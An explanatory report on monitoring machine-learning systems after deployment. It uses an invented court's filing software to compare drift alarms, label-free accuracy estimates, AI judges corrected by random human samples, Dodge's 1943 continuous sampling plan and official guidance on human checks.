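Some businesses have too many cases for people to label a useful share of them. *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples* (Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues, 2022) describes models that forecast how much of each product a retailer will sell at each location. A large retailer has tens or hundreds of millions of possible combinations of product and location, and one data scientist looks after many such models for several customers.

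In some fields, such as lending, the labels come too late to be much help. According to Naveed and colleagues, organisations therefore use drift in the inputs and outputs as a stand-in for accuracy.

By this argument, the court could stop its monthly random checks and call in clerks only when the software raises an alarm. That is safe only if the software can measure, without labels, something that changes when accuracy changes.

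### Comparing the inputs

The simplest monitors compare recent inputs with a reference set, such as the filings from the court's approval test. For a numerical input, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test. Take the number of pages in a filing. For every possible length, the software calculates the share of filings that are no longer than that, once for the reference set (F₁) and once for the current month (F₂). The KS distance is the largest gap between the two shares:

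D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

Suppose 60% of the reference filings have five pages or fewer, compared with 52% of this month's filings, and the gap is smaller at every other length. Then D, the largest gap, is 0.08. With 10,000 filings in each set, D would exceed about 0.019 by chance only 5% of the time, so the change is statistically significant.

For categories, many organisations use the population stability index (PSI). If eᵢ is the expected share of category i, from the reference set, and aᵢ is its actual share now, the index is:

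PSI = the sum over all categories of (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

When the court's scans rise from 10% to 30% of filings, and digital originals fall from 90% to 70%, the calculation is:

(0.30 − 0.10) × ln(0.30/0.10) + (0.70 − 0.90) × ln(0.70/0.90) = 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.27

Under a common rule of thumb, an index value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large change. The court's monitor would raise an alarm, which would be justified because errors have doubled. The index is less useful for detecting the court's other problems.

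| Change | What the index compares | PSI | Errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans rise from 10% to 30% of filings | Type of filing | 0.27 | From 200 to 400 |
| Scans fall from 30% to 10% of filings | Type of filing | 0.27 | From 400 to 200 |
| An update empties 200 case numbers | Case number present or empty | 0.004 | From 200 to 396 |
| A fee exemption ends | Any input | 0 | From 200 to 392 |

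The index measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a change that halves the errors sets off the same alarm as one that doubles them. The empty case numbers barely change the index, because they rise only from 10% to 12% of filings. A test of statistical significance would detect that rise.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other methods try to estimate the accuracy itself. The one that takes the least work uses the model's own confidence. If a model is right on 90% of the cases in which it reports 90% confidence, and likewise at every other level, its average confidence equals its accuracy. But *FMMO* (2026) points out that this estimate is based on the model's scores, not on true labels, so it is only as good as those scores. The scores can become unreliable when the inputs change. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports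 a test on artificially altered pictures in which estimates from a classifier's raw confidence were wrong by about 40 percentage points on average. The best correction reduced the average error to 8.5 points, still far too large for a court worried about a two-point fall.

A second approach reweights old labels to fit the new mix of cases. The court did this by hand when it worked out that 30% scans would lower accuracy to 96%. With hundreds of inputs, software can do the same by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, which statisticians call importance weighting.

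The third approach looks for disagreement between models. Nguyen and colleagues call their version D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring. It has three steps:

1. **Train.** Engineers build the model so that its last layer yields a range of plausible versions of the model instead of a single one.
2. **Calibrate.** The software takes a batch of familiar cases without their labels, and measures how often each version gives a different answer from the main model. It keeps the highest of these disagreement rates, then repeats the exercise on many batches to learn what is normal.
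3. **Deploy.** The software calculates the same figure for a batch of new cases, and raises an alarm if it is higher than, say, 95% of the normal values.

Suppose the highest disagreement rate between versions of the model exceeds 6% in only one in twenty batches of familiar filings. If it reaches 9% on this month's filings, the versions are disagreeing on cases that the training data did little to settle, and the main model's answers may well be guesses. The court could not add this check to software it rents, because the supplier has to build it into the model.

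D3M can work with very few cases. In tests, its alarm was set to allow false alarms 10% of the time. When accuracy had fallen, batches of 50 cases triggered the alarm 99% of the time for slides of lymph-node tissue, 74% for everyday pictures and 69% for heart-disease records. With batches of ten, the figures were 89%, 40% and 38%. The heart-disease results varied widely between runs, which Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness.

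### Does drift predict a loss of accuracy?

Eck and colleagues tested whether drift could give early warning of worse forecasts. During March 2022, they followed three sales models, each on a different retail dataset, and compared each day's inputs and forecasts with those from training. Actual sales became available after seven days, so they could also measure the forecasts' errors without manual labelling.

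Every reported KS test was highly significant, although the errors stayed about the same throughout. The tests were significant largely because the samples were so large. With 332,000 cases in each sample, a KS distance of only 0.0033 is significant at the usual 5% level, and with 13.5 million the threshold falls to about 0.0005. On 20 March, one model's forecasts had a KS distance of 0.065 from those in training, a gap that chance would almost never produce but that made no practical difference. A significance test only shows whether a change is real, and with a large enough intake it will flag nearly every change, including those that don't matter.

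Eck and colleagues had about one to three and a half weeks of data for each model, and none of the models got worse. The study therefore shows that drift alarms can be false, but it could not show whether they also go off before a real decline.

Later studies of longer or more varied records have had similar results. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) found no statistically significant drop in the performance of a fraud classifier trained on the earliest period of its data, even though the inputs shifted over time. The model in the Perth emergency department also kept its accuracy while its inputs drifted.

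*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) includes a comparison with a real loss in performance. Guan and Zhou ran an unaltered model that sorts tissue images into tumour and normal on images from five hospitals. Three hospitals used the same type of scanner and served as the reference, while the other two each used a different type. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of these two and measured the shift in four ways.

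All four measures showed a large shift at both hospitals. On two of them, the distance from the reference was roughly 25 times the normal variation. Yet the model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at one hospital and rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other. On a third measure, the hospital where AUROC rose had drifted about twice as far as the one where it fell, so a manager who used that measure to decide which hospital needed help would have chosen the wrong one.

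The model's confidence was more informative. At the hospital where the model failed, its predicted probabilities clustered around 50%, and an indicator based on confidence tracked the loss closely. This is good evidence that outputs can be worth monitoring as well as inputs. But it comes from two hospitals, both with equipment that differed from the reference, and a model can also be highly confident when it is wrong.

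D3M was designed to ignore harmless drift, and Nguyen and colleagues tested this on records from general internal medicine wards. They trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then ran it on data from each later half-year. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, while the older methods in the comparison raised alarms more often. The researchers then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of other ages. This time performance fell clearly, and all the methods, including D3M, detected the drop.

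So D3M's advantage on the hospital data was that it avoided false alarms. The researchers had also constructed the harmful shift, which was large. Neither test included a decline caused by a change in medical practice or in how staff recorded the data.

The cause of a change in the data matters a great deal, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues show in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), using data from a music streaming service. Their model predicts which subscribers will leave, partly from how much they listen. They simulated three situations. In the first, users actually listened less. In the second, a fault in joining two tables set the recorded listening of a random half of users to zero. The third combined the two. They then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, in three ways. The first assumed that nothing had changed,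 the second used importance weighting, and the third used optimal transport, which matches new cases to old ones on the assumption that the recorded inputs have changed but the right answers have not.

| What changed | Error if one assumes no change | Error with importance weighting | Error with optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the listening records went to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
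| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting was nearly perfect when users' behaviour had changed. When the records were wrong instead, it treated active users whose records falsely showed zero as if they had lost interest, and did worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Optimal transport did poorly when behaviour had changed. When both changes happened together, assuming that nothing had changed worked best of the three methods.

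Leest and colleagues propose to fix this by recording what happens at each step of data preparation, so that software can reproduce a known fault on old labelled cases and measure how much accuracy falls. This generally improved the estimates in their experiments, which used simulated faults. The method works only for the steps that an organisation records, so a fault elsewhere would still distort the estimates.

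Drift alarms measure accuracy poorly, but they are useful as a prompt to check the system. For example, a monitor for missing inputs would have been worth having in Kopanitsa's four healthcare systems.

### Why a changed rule stays hidden

The end of the fee exemption is a harder problem, and better software of the same kind can't solve it. The court's accuracy is a sum over every kind of filing x:

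accuracy = the sum of P(x) × P(the software's answer is right, given x)

A monitor that uses only inputs can measure the first factor, P(x), but not the second, which requires labels. For the filings that had been exempt, only the second factor changed. The product was 0.02 × 0.98 in June and 0.02 × 0.02 in July.

The same reasoning covers any alarm that a program calculates from the inputs, however elaborate. If P(X) is the same in July as in June, the alarm is equally likely to sound in both months. An alarm that sounds falsely in 2% of ordinary months will also sound in 2% of months after the new rule, so it detects the rule no better than chance. Collecting more filings doesn't help, and neither does monitoring the software's answers, its confidence or the disagreement among its versions, because all of these depend only on the inputs as long as the model stays the same. D3M's mathematical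 guarantee therefore assumes that the right answer for a given input is the same in training and in use.

The right answers and the inputs often change together, as they did in the pandemic, and an alarm about the inputs may lead someone to discover both changes. But a court can't rely on that, and an organisation that looks for errors only after an alarm will miss those that arise when the right answers change and the inputs don't.

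Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022), in *MLDEMON*, tested that policy on eight streams of data, including an email inbox, Australian weather records and photographs of faces. They compared three ways of deciding when to ask an expert for a label. The first asked at regular intervals. The second asked only when the model's confidence scores, or the images themselves in one case, showed an anomaly. The third was their own method, MLDemon, which works as follows:

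1. It gives each new case an anomaly score.
2. It ranks the score against all earlier ones.
3. It asks for labels more often when the rank is high and less often when it is low, but always keeps above a minimum rate.

Asking for labels only after an anomaly usually beat asking at regular intervals, but sometimes did much worse. MLDemon had the best balance of labels and error in 19 of 24 comparisons. When labels were scarce, its accuracy estimates were about 20% closer to the truth than the anomaly-only policy's with the same number of labels. Ginart and colleagues also proved that the anomaly-only policy has no useful guarantee in the worst case, since nobody ever asks for a label if the detector never flags anything. MLDemon's minimum labeling rate protects it against a bad detector.

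The proof assumes that accuracy changes gradually, an assumption that an overnight database update breaks. The method also treats every expert label as immediate and correct. Still, it was an early and careful attempt to replace routine labels with alarms, although its designers kept some routine labels.

### A language model as judge

A language model that acts as a judge escapes part of this problem, because people can tell it the rules. The court could set one up in four steps:

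1. A senior clerk writes instructions that contain the current filing rules and define an error.
2. A program sends the judge these instructions and an image of the original filing, without the software's decision.
3. The judge decides whether the court should accept the filing and gives a reason.
4. The program compares the two decisions and flags the filing if they differ.

If the clerk adds the new fee rule on 1 July, the judge can flag the unpaid filings that the software accepts. If the clerk forgets, the judge will probably accept them too. The judge will also repeat an upstream fault if it reads the database record instead of the document.

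On some tasks, such a judge agrees with a person nearly as well as a second person would, partly because people themselves disagree. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge and six human annotators decided whether chatbot responses broke particular rules. The judge agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports agreement as kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the hardest category, kappa was 0.52 between judge and human and 0.54 between two humans.

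Results elsewhere are weaker. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model agreed with human labels on about 83% of several thousand picture-caption pairs. The paper keeps human labels as its standard and concludes that o3 comes close to an additional annotator but is not interchangeable with one. Small models can do much worse. In *ARHN* (2026), three open models reached kappas of only 0.31 to 0.37 on 500 deliberately difficult search results, and the largest model did best.

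A judge's mistakes also tend to lean in one direction. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) used a judge to grade a language model's answers to legal questions, and the judge agreed with human raters on 88.3% of them. It marked 10.8% of the answers wrong when people had accepted them, and accepted only 0.9% that people had marked wrong. It therefore put the error rate at 37.9%, compared with 28% by the human labels. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), the judge and a human agreed on 80.4% of 521 details in references, and many of the disagreements arose because the judge treated the preprint and published versions of an article as different works. Systematic mistakes like this don't cancel out over 10,000 filings, as random ones partly would.

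Agreement of 80% to 90% would be useless for the court. At 98% accuracy the software makes 200 errors a month, while a judge that disagreed with the clerks on 12% of filings would do so 1,200 times, so most of its flags would probably be false. A judge that approved everything would agree with the clerks on 98% of filings and find no errors. The tasks in these studies are mostly harder than checking a filing against written rules, so a court's judge might well do better, but the court would have to measure this on its own filings.

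### Correcting the judge with a random sample

The court doesn't have to choose between a judge that reads everything and clerks who read a little. In 2023 Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of machine ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the version for an AI judge:

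θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) × the sum of (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

Here p̂ is the error rate that the judge reports for all filings, and m is the number of filings in the random human sample. For each filing in that sample, Ŷ is 1 if the judge labels the software's decision an error and 0 if not, and Y records the clerk's judgment in the same way. The sum measures how far the judge overcounts or undercounts errors, and the formula subtracts it.

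Suppose the judge flags 300 of the month's 10,000 filings, or 3%. The clerks check 200 filings at random, with these results:

| | Clerk finds an error | Clerk finds no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags an error | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Judge flags nothing | 3 | 191 | 194 |
| Total | 8 | 192 | 200 |

In this sample the judge reported six errors and the clerks found eight, so the judge undercounted by two in 200, or one percentage point. The corrected estimate is:

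3% − (−1%) = 4%

The judge makes the estimate more precise. The clerks found eight errors in 200 checks, which also gives 4%, but with a 95% margin of about 2.7 points either way. The corrected figure has a margin of about 2 points, roughly what 375 random checks without a judge would give. The estimate of the judge's bias is just as rough, and 200 checks are too few to prove that the judge undercounts at all.

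The gain depends on how often the judge and the clerks disagree, because the formula replaces uncertainty about the errors with uncertainty about the disagreements. In the example they disagree on 2% of filings, which is half the error rate. If they disagreed on 12%, the margin would grow to almost five points, and the court would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge. A 12% disagreement rate does less harm where errors are common. With 28% of answers wrong, as in *Beyond Case Law*, a judge with that rate could make each human label as informative as nearly two labels without the judge.

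A refinement called PPI++ deals with poor judges by giving the judge's scores a weight between 0 and 1, which it estimates from the data. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that, with large samples, this method is never less powerful than using the human labels alone. With very few labels it can do worse than ordinary statistics, and the paper's software does not report results from fewer than 15 labels.

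**The correction needs fresh human labels.** It is fair only if the clerks sample at random from the same filings the judge scored. If the supplier updates the judge in March, February's correction no longer applies. A court that stopped sampling would go back to a figure of 3%, 2% or 6% and could not tell how far it was from the truth.

### Recidiviz's practice

Recidiviz, a nonprofit that builds software for prisons, probation and parole, has published an unusually specific account of a judge in regular use. One of its products transcribes meetings between officers and the people they supervise and picks out the important facts. A mistake can do serious harm, for example if a note records that someone uses drugs when he said he doesn't.

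*How We Deploy AI, and Why We Do It Carefully* (Inagaki, 2026) describes four phases of deployment at Recidiviz. In the first, the product handles up to 20 meetings a week, and trained reviewers read every output within two business days. In the second, with up to 50 meetings, reviewers still read every output, but an AI judge also scores them so that Recidiviz can compare the two. In the third, with up to 200 meetings, people review 10% of outputs, including all those the judge flags. In the fourth, after general release, the judge scores every output, and people read all those it flags for a significant error and a sample of those it rates as good. If there is a sustained rise in errors, the product returns to the previous phase.

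Inagaki accepts much of the case for automation because people cannot keep reading every note as use grows. But he writes that human evaluation "never stops", because the underlying models can change unpredictably and last month's error rate may not hold next month. Reviewers also check outputs rated good to find kinds of error that the automated judge misses. The account gives no error rates, sample sizes or figures for the judge's agreement with people, so it is evidence of what one cautious organisation thinks necessary, but not of how well the arrangement works.

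The invented court can put numbers on a similar design. If the proportions in its sample hold for the whole month, about 250 of the judge's 300 flags are real errors, and another 150 errors are among the 9,700 filings it did not flag. Suppose the clerks read all 300 flagged filings and a random 200 of the rest, in which they should find about three errors. The estimated total is:

250 + (3/200) × 9,700 = about 396 errors

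This takes 500 checks. If the clerks drew all 500 at random, their estimate would be about as precise, but they would find and correct only about 20 errors instead of about 250. The court therefore has good reason to use a judge this accurate. The 200 random checks are still its only evidence of the 150 errors the judge missed.

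## The case for targeting or reducing human checks

With the AI judge in place, the court's clerks read the 300 filings most likely to be wrong and another 200 chosen at random. Some managers would drop the random draw because it finds so few errors per check. Others would keep it while the software is new and reduce it as good results accumulate.

### More errors per hour

In confidence-based review, the software passes a case to a person whenever its confidence in its answer falls below a threshold the operator has set. The person's decision then replaces the software's. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) on using AI to track the side effects of medicines, describes this as one way to divide work between people and software.

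Suppose the invented court's 200 monthly errors are spread like this:

| Software's confidence | Filings a month | Errors | Error rate | Errors found in 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 200 | 60 | 30% | 60 |
| 70% to 95% | 800 | 60 | 7.5% | 15 |
| Above 95% | 9,000 | 80 | 0.9% | about 2 |
| All filings | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 4 |

Clerks who spend their 17 hours a month checking the filings the software is least certain about correct 60 errors, while clerks who sample from the whole intake correct four. Targeted checks therefore help many more of the people whose filings the software got wrong.

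The stakes can matter more than the uncertainty. The harm that a check prevents, on average, is:

chance of an error × harm if nobody corrects it

If wrongly rejecting a tenant's answer to an eviction claim does 50 times as much harm as mishandling a change of address, checking an eviction answer with a 2% chance of error has a value of 0.02 × 50 = 1. Checking a change of address with a 30% chance of error has a value of only 0.3. A court that ranked its filings by the system's confidence alone would check the change of address first, even though checking the eviction answer has more value. But the factor of 50 is a judgment, and reliable estimates of the chance of error require labels.

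Plain random selection finds too few very rare events to be useful. Drug-safety databases contain reports of suspected side effects, and software searches them for pairs of reports about the same event. CIOMS calculates that if 10% of a million reports have a single duplicate, a randomly chosen pair has a one in ten million chance of being a match. Testers therefore have to look for examples where duplicates are likely. This can make the software seem better than it is, because the duplicates that are hardest to find are less likely to get into the test.

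CIOMS also notes that people are more likely to miss very rare errors than common ones, which is another reason to put reviewers where errors are frequent.

### Errors made with high confidence

In the court's example, 80 of the software's 200 errors are on filings where its confidence was above 95%, so clerks who review only the lowest-confidence filings never see those errors.

These errors can also increase without any change in what the clerks find. For example, if the software is more than 95% confident about every filing of that type, errors in the top group rise from 80 to 272 after the fee exemption ends, but the clerks still find 60 among the 200 least certain filings.

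The ICO lists giving priority to uncertain or ambiguous cases as an option for human review of accuracy. It takes the idea from active learning, in which people label the cases that would teach a model the most. Selecting cases this way is sensible for training but measures accuracy poorly. Participants in the workshops that informed Rao and colleagues' report named the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easiest to get, as a major challenge in monitoring.

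Checking only the cases that the software flags has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show how many cases the software missed. If a drug-safety program flags reports of serious reactions, reviewers of those reports can see how many really are serious. They can't measure the program's recall, the share of all serious reports that it flagged, because nobody read the reports it didn't flag.

A small random sample is enough to expose a fault like the fee rule. Suppose the clerks add 50 random checks a month, taking about four hours, from the 9,800 filings they would otherwise never see. In the first month, they have a 64% chance of drawing at least one of the 196 unpaid filings that the software wrongly accepts. Within three months, the chance rises to 95%. One such filing is enough to expose the fault, provided the clerk recognises the new rule and asks an engineer to find the rest.

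If the extra errors had nothing visible in common, 50 checks would be much less useful. The expected number of errors among them would rise from 0.7 to 1.7 a month, so a single month's count would prove very little. A court that also wants a usable accuracy figure needs a few hundred random checks, though it can pool several months to get them.

### What a long record earns

After two years of 200 checks a month, the court has 4,800 labels, and another month adds little to what it knows about past accuracy. CIOMS accepts that the court may reduce its checks at this point. It describes people reviewing a high percentage of outputs at first, then gradually reducing the frequency, number or depth of checks as confidence grows. Texas court staff cut their review time in much the same way. However, CIOMS accepts this only on the condition that the organisation defines its indicators in advance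 and human experts examine samples of the output.

A manager who cuts the checks is betting that accuracy will rarely fall, and the record says less about that than its size suggests. Two years without a fall are only 24 monthly observations, however many filings they include. If the chance of a fall is c in any month, the chance of 24 clean months is:

(1 − c)²⁴

The chance of two years without a fall stays above 5% until c, the monthly chance of a fall, reaches about 12%. At that rate, there would be a 78% chance of a fall in the third year. The true monthly chance is probably much lower, but two good years can't rule out 12%, even assuming that every month carries the same risk and that the court would have noticed any fall.

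The need for checks may also vary over time. A court that has kept the same version of the model, the same forms and the same scanner for two years has a better case for fewer checks than one whose supplier updates the model every quarter. *Why AI Is Changing What Good Validation Looks Like*, a trade article in Pharma Focus Europe, argues that trust in an AI system has to be re-established with every new version, update and further year in use.

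The court can estimate the effects of doing fewer checks. Going from 200 random checks a month to 50 would save about 12.5 hours a month. With 50 checks, an alarm set at four errors a month would go off falsely in about 2% of months. It would take about seven months on average to detect a fall to 96% accuracy, compared with 2.5 months with 200 checks, and the software would make about 950 more errors before the alarm.

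If such a fall happens once in five years, the court saves 750 hours of clerks' time in exchange for those 950 errors, or about 47 minutes per error. That may be worthwhile for a misfiled change of address but surely isn't for an eviction answer. If accuracy falls once a year, the saving drops to less than ten minutes per error, and reducing checks becomes hard to defend for most filings. The case for fewer checks therefore depends on errors doing little harm and the system being stable, as well as on past accuracy.

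### Dodge's plan of 1943

Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published an exact rule for reducing checks and restoring them in *A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (1943). He wrote it for factories where items come off a production line one after another. In the court it would work like this:

1. Clerks check every filing until i filings in a row are right.
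2. They then check only a random fraction, f, of the filings.
3. At the first error, they return to step 1.

The clerks correct every error they find. If the software's error rate is p, the average share of filings they check over the long run is:

F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

The term (1 − p)ⁱ is the chance that i filings in a row are right. When errors become more common, clean runs take longer to achieve and sampling periods end sooner, so the share rises.

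With i = 50, f = 2% and a 2% error rate, the clerks check an average of 87 filings to complete a clean run of 50. They then sample one filing in fifty, and an average of 2,500 filings go by, 50 of them checked, before a sampled one is wrong. In total, they check an average of 137 of every 2,587 filings, or about 5%. At a 4% error rate, they check about 14%.

| Software's error rate | Average share checked | Checks a month | Errors left after correction |
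|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.3% | about 330 | about 97 |
| 2% | 5.3% | about 530 | about 190 |
| 4% | 14% | about 1,360 | about 350 |
| 6% | 31% | about 3,100 | about 410 |
| 10% | 80% | about 8,000 | about 200 |

The last column rises and then falls because, when the software is very poor, the clerks check so many filings that they correct most of its errors. With these settings, the average share of wrong decisions that leave the court never exceeds about 4.1%, whatever the software's error rate. Engineers call this ceiling the average outgoing quality limit.

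A court that approved its software at 98% accuracy might want a lower ceiling. With i = 100, the ceiling drops to about 2.1%, but at a 2% error rate the clerks would check about 1,330 filings a month instead of 530.

Even the looser version takes more work than the court's present 200 checks, which amount to Dodge's second step on its own. In return, the response to an error starts without a meeting or a manager's decision. The rule also keeps the checks at 2% or more, however long the run of right answers, because without any sampling the court could not find the first error that brings the full checks back.

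### What the plan assumes

Dodge's formula assumes that errors occur at random and at a steady rate. In 1953 the statistician Gerald Lieberman worked out the worst case without that assumption, in which every filing is right while clerks are checking everything and wrong once they start to sample. With the court's settings, an average of 50 wrong filings would follow every 50 right ones, and the clerks would catch only the last wrong one. About 49% of all decisions would then leave the court wrong, compared with the 4.1% ceiling.

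Ordinary filing software cannot time its errors like that. But new rules and database updates take effect at particular times, often during a sampling period, because sampling periods cover most of the filings. The ceiling is therefore an average over many months of steady operation and offers no protection in any single week.

The plan also depends on getting results quickly. A factory inspector could test an item as it left the line and start full inspection with the next one. If a court's clerks take a week to check a sampled filing, about 2,300 more filings go through before the result can trigger full checking. The plan doesn't work for a lender that waits years for its labels.

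At a 10% error rate, checks would take clerks about 670 hours a month, roughly the work of four full-time staff. A court that can't find those staff could hold back the unchecked filings, but that would bring back the delays it bought the software to avoid.

Returning to full checks at the first error suits a process in which errors are rare and mean that something has gone wrong. The court expects two errors in every hundred filings even when its software is working normally. Under this rule, it would return to full checks about four times a month with no change in accuracy, and clerks might soon stop taking the switch seriously. Dodge and his colleague Mary Torrey published less strict versions in 1951. In one, inspectors return to full checks only if they find a second defect within a set number of sampled items. Recidiviz waits even longer, moving its product back a phase only after a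 sustained rise in errors.

The plan does not estimate accuracy by itself, but the court can estimate it from the same checks by weighting them as in stratified sampling. An error found during a sampling period counts as 50 errors, and one found during full checks counts as one. The workload is also a rough signal of accuracy, which has probably fallen if the number of checks rises from about 530 a month to more than 1,300.

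### What official texts ask for after approval

The five main official texts below don't specify how many checks an organisation should keep. None requires human checks of randomly chosen cases, though one comes close.

**The EU's manufacturing rules for medicines.** The European Union's guidance on good manufacturing practice is due to get an annex on AI, Annex 22, which is not yet in force. The EU consulted on a draft from July to October 2025. IntuitionLabs (2026), a vendor that tracks the rules, reports that no final text had replaced the draft by August 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of European medicines regulators, give early 2027 as the expected publication date.

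The 2025 draft would have manufacturers regularly monitor a model's performance and watch for drift in its inputs. It also suggests that a model might return "undecided" instead of a prediction when its confidence is very low. The draft says that someone may have to review every output if the manufacturer tested the model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision with its help. It does not call for a continuing random sample.

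The final text may differ a good deal from the draft. The draft ruled out generative AI and other adaptive or probabilistic models for critical uses in manufacturing, according to *Good manufacturing practice*, the European Medicines Agency's page about a workshop it held on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Responses to the consultation suggested support for allowing these models, and the agency is reconsidering. It asked the workshop's experts how much human oversight would still be necessary if the models had guardrails (automatic limits on what they can do), and how guardrails could stay effective as a model drifts or its supplier updates it.

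**The CIOMS report on drug safety.** CIOMS's *Working Group XIV* web page dates the report to 4 December 2025. The report's expert advice, which is not law, is that some human oversight is generally necessary and that an organisation that leaves people out of a process should justify this with a risk assessment. Monitoring should continue even if the model no longer learns and outperformed people in the organisation's tests.

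How much people should check depends on the risk. CIOMS borrows a scheme from the US Food and Drug Administration in which risk rises with the model's influence on a decision and with the harm a wrong decision would cause. Under that scheme, the court's software would be riskiest when it rejects an eviction answer with no clerk involved.

CIOMS also recommends restoring checks when performance declines. For example, if a program fails to recognise some serious reactions, people could review every case it labelled non-serious until they understand the problem. After a change to the system, reviewers should prioritise samples that test the change. This approach resembles Dodge's plan, but CIOMS gives no numbers. An organisation has to choose its own equivalents of i and f and document its criteria for stricter or lighter checks. The chapters on risk and oversight recommend sampling outputs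 but do not specify random sampling.

European regulators plan to consult on their own guidance for AI in drug safety in the second quarter of 2027. Human oversight ranked first in early results from a survey of regulators and companies about what the guidance should cover.

The College of Policing says that crossing a threshold a police force has set in advance should trigger human review, retesting, retraining and a return to the force's ethics committee. Even if no threshold is crossed, it wants forces to retrain and retest a tool at regular intervals, with the frequency and extent of testing in proportion to the tool's risks. Under this approach, human review of live cases may begin only after a threshold is crossed. If a force bases its thresholds on automatic measures alone, it could miss a change in what the right answers are, at least until the next test.

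The UK data-protection regulator, the ICO, comes closest to requiring a sample. It expects organisations to have a person review an AI system's accuracy and to write a test plan that states the sampling method and size. It separately expects regular monitoring or testing, with thresholds that trigger further accuracy tests. One test it suggests is running the old decision process alongside the AI system and investigating any significant differences.

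An organisation could meet the ICO's expectations with a monthly random check of 200 cases. It could apparently also comply by recording "the 200 least certain cases" as its sampling method, since the guidance does not require a random sample or specify how often human review should take place. The guidance is under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act.

Rao and colleagues' report for NIST, the US standards institute, describes what practitioners and researchers find difficult but sets no requirements. It is based on 87 papers and on three workshops in 2025 that drew about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants described a lack of trusted standards for monitoring and a shortage of cases with known right answers. They also said that human review is expensive and hard to expand as quickly as the systems it covers. The report lists how to balance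 automatic and human-validated monitoring as an open question.

| Text | Status | Continuing monitoring or tests | Human checks | Must the cases be random? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex 22 | Draft, not in force | Performance and inputs | Possibly every output, when a person decides with a less-tested model's help | No |
| CIOMS | Expert advice | Yes, with frequency set by risk | Some oversight as a rule, with the amount set by risk | No |
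| College of Policing | Guidance for UK police | Regular retesting, in proportion to risk | After a threshold is crossed | No |
| ICO | Regulator's guidance, under review | Regular monitoring or testing | Review of accuracy, with a stated sampling method and size | No, but a random sample would comply |
| Rao and colleagues | Report on gaps in practice | Sets no requirements | Sets no requirements | No |

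Basing the amount of checking on risk is reasonable, since a fixed number would be too high for some uses and too low for others. But this is circular, because an organisation judges risk partly by how often the system is wrong, and if it has cut its random checks to zero, it no longer has a current error rate.

### Machine-marked essays

Examiners have combined machine scores with human checks for more than 25 years. In 1999 a program called e-rater replaced one of the two people who marked each essay in the Graduate Management Admission Test (GMAT), an entrance exam for business schools. If the program's score differed from the human's by more than one point on the six-point scale, another person marked the essay. In *Automated Evaluation of Essays and Short Answers* (2001), Burstein, Leacock and Swartz reported that e-rater had scored more than 750,000 GMAT essays and that its agreement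 with human readers was consistently above 97%.

Agreement within one point is a lenient test. A program that gave every essay a 4 would meet it for every essay that a person marked 3, 4 or 5. The arrangement was still cautious, because a person read each essay and the examiners could see at once if the two sets of marks began to diverge.

School exams in the US later moved to partial checks. The journalist Todd Feathers surveyed the states for the technology site Motherboard in 2019 and found at least 21 that used automated essay scoring. A person also marked every essay in three states, while people in the other 18 marked only a random share of between 5% and 20%.

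Even 5% is a large sample when the volume is high. If a state tests 100,000 pupils, a 5% sample gives it 5,000 essays with both a machine mark and a human one, about twice as many checks as the invented court makes in a year. The state could measure overall agreement precisely and still have enough essays to compare some smaller groups, such as pupils who are learning English. But no person would check the marks of the other 95,000 pupils, so the sample is much better for finding problems with the marking system than for catching an individual pupil's wrong mark.

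Texas now combines targeted and random checks. In April 2024 the Texas Tribune reported that the state would use a program to score written answers in its school tests, and that people would rescore about a quarter of them. The program sends human scorers the answers it scores with low confidence and those it can't process, such as answers with unfamiliar slang or in a language other than English. It also sends them a random sample so that they can check its work. The state expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers, down from about 6,000 the year before, and to save $15 million to $20 million a year.

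## Whether human checkers can be relied on

The calculations for the invented court assume that the clerks are always right. They will sometimes be wrong, and every approach to checking depends on them. Random checks use their labels directly, correcting an AI judge's results requires their labels, and targeted review works only if the reviewer recognises the error.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation based on the US food-assistance programme, includes a design in which staff review the cases that AI flags and carry out ordinary reviews among the rest. If a reviewer fails to correct a flagged case, nobody looks at it again. Reviewers' mistakes therefore harm this design more than errors that the AI fails to flag.

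### Accepting the system's answer

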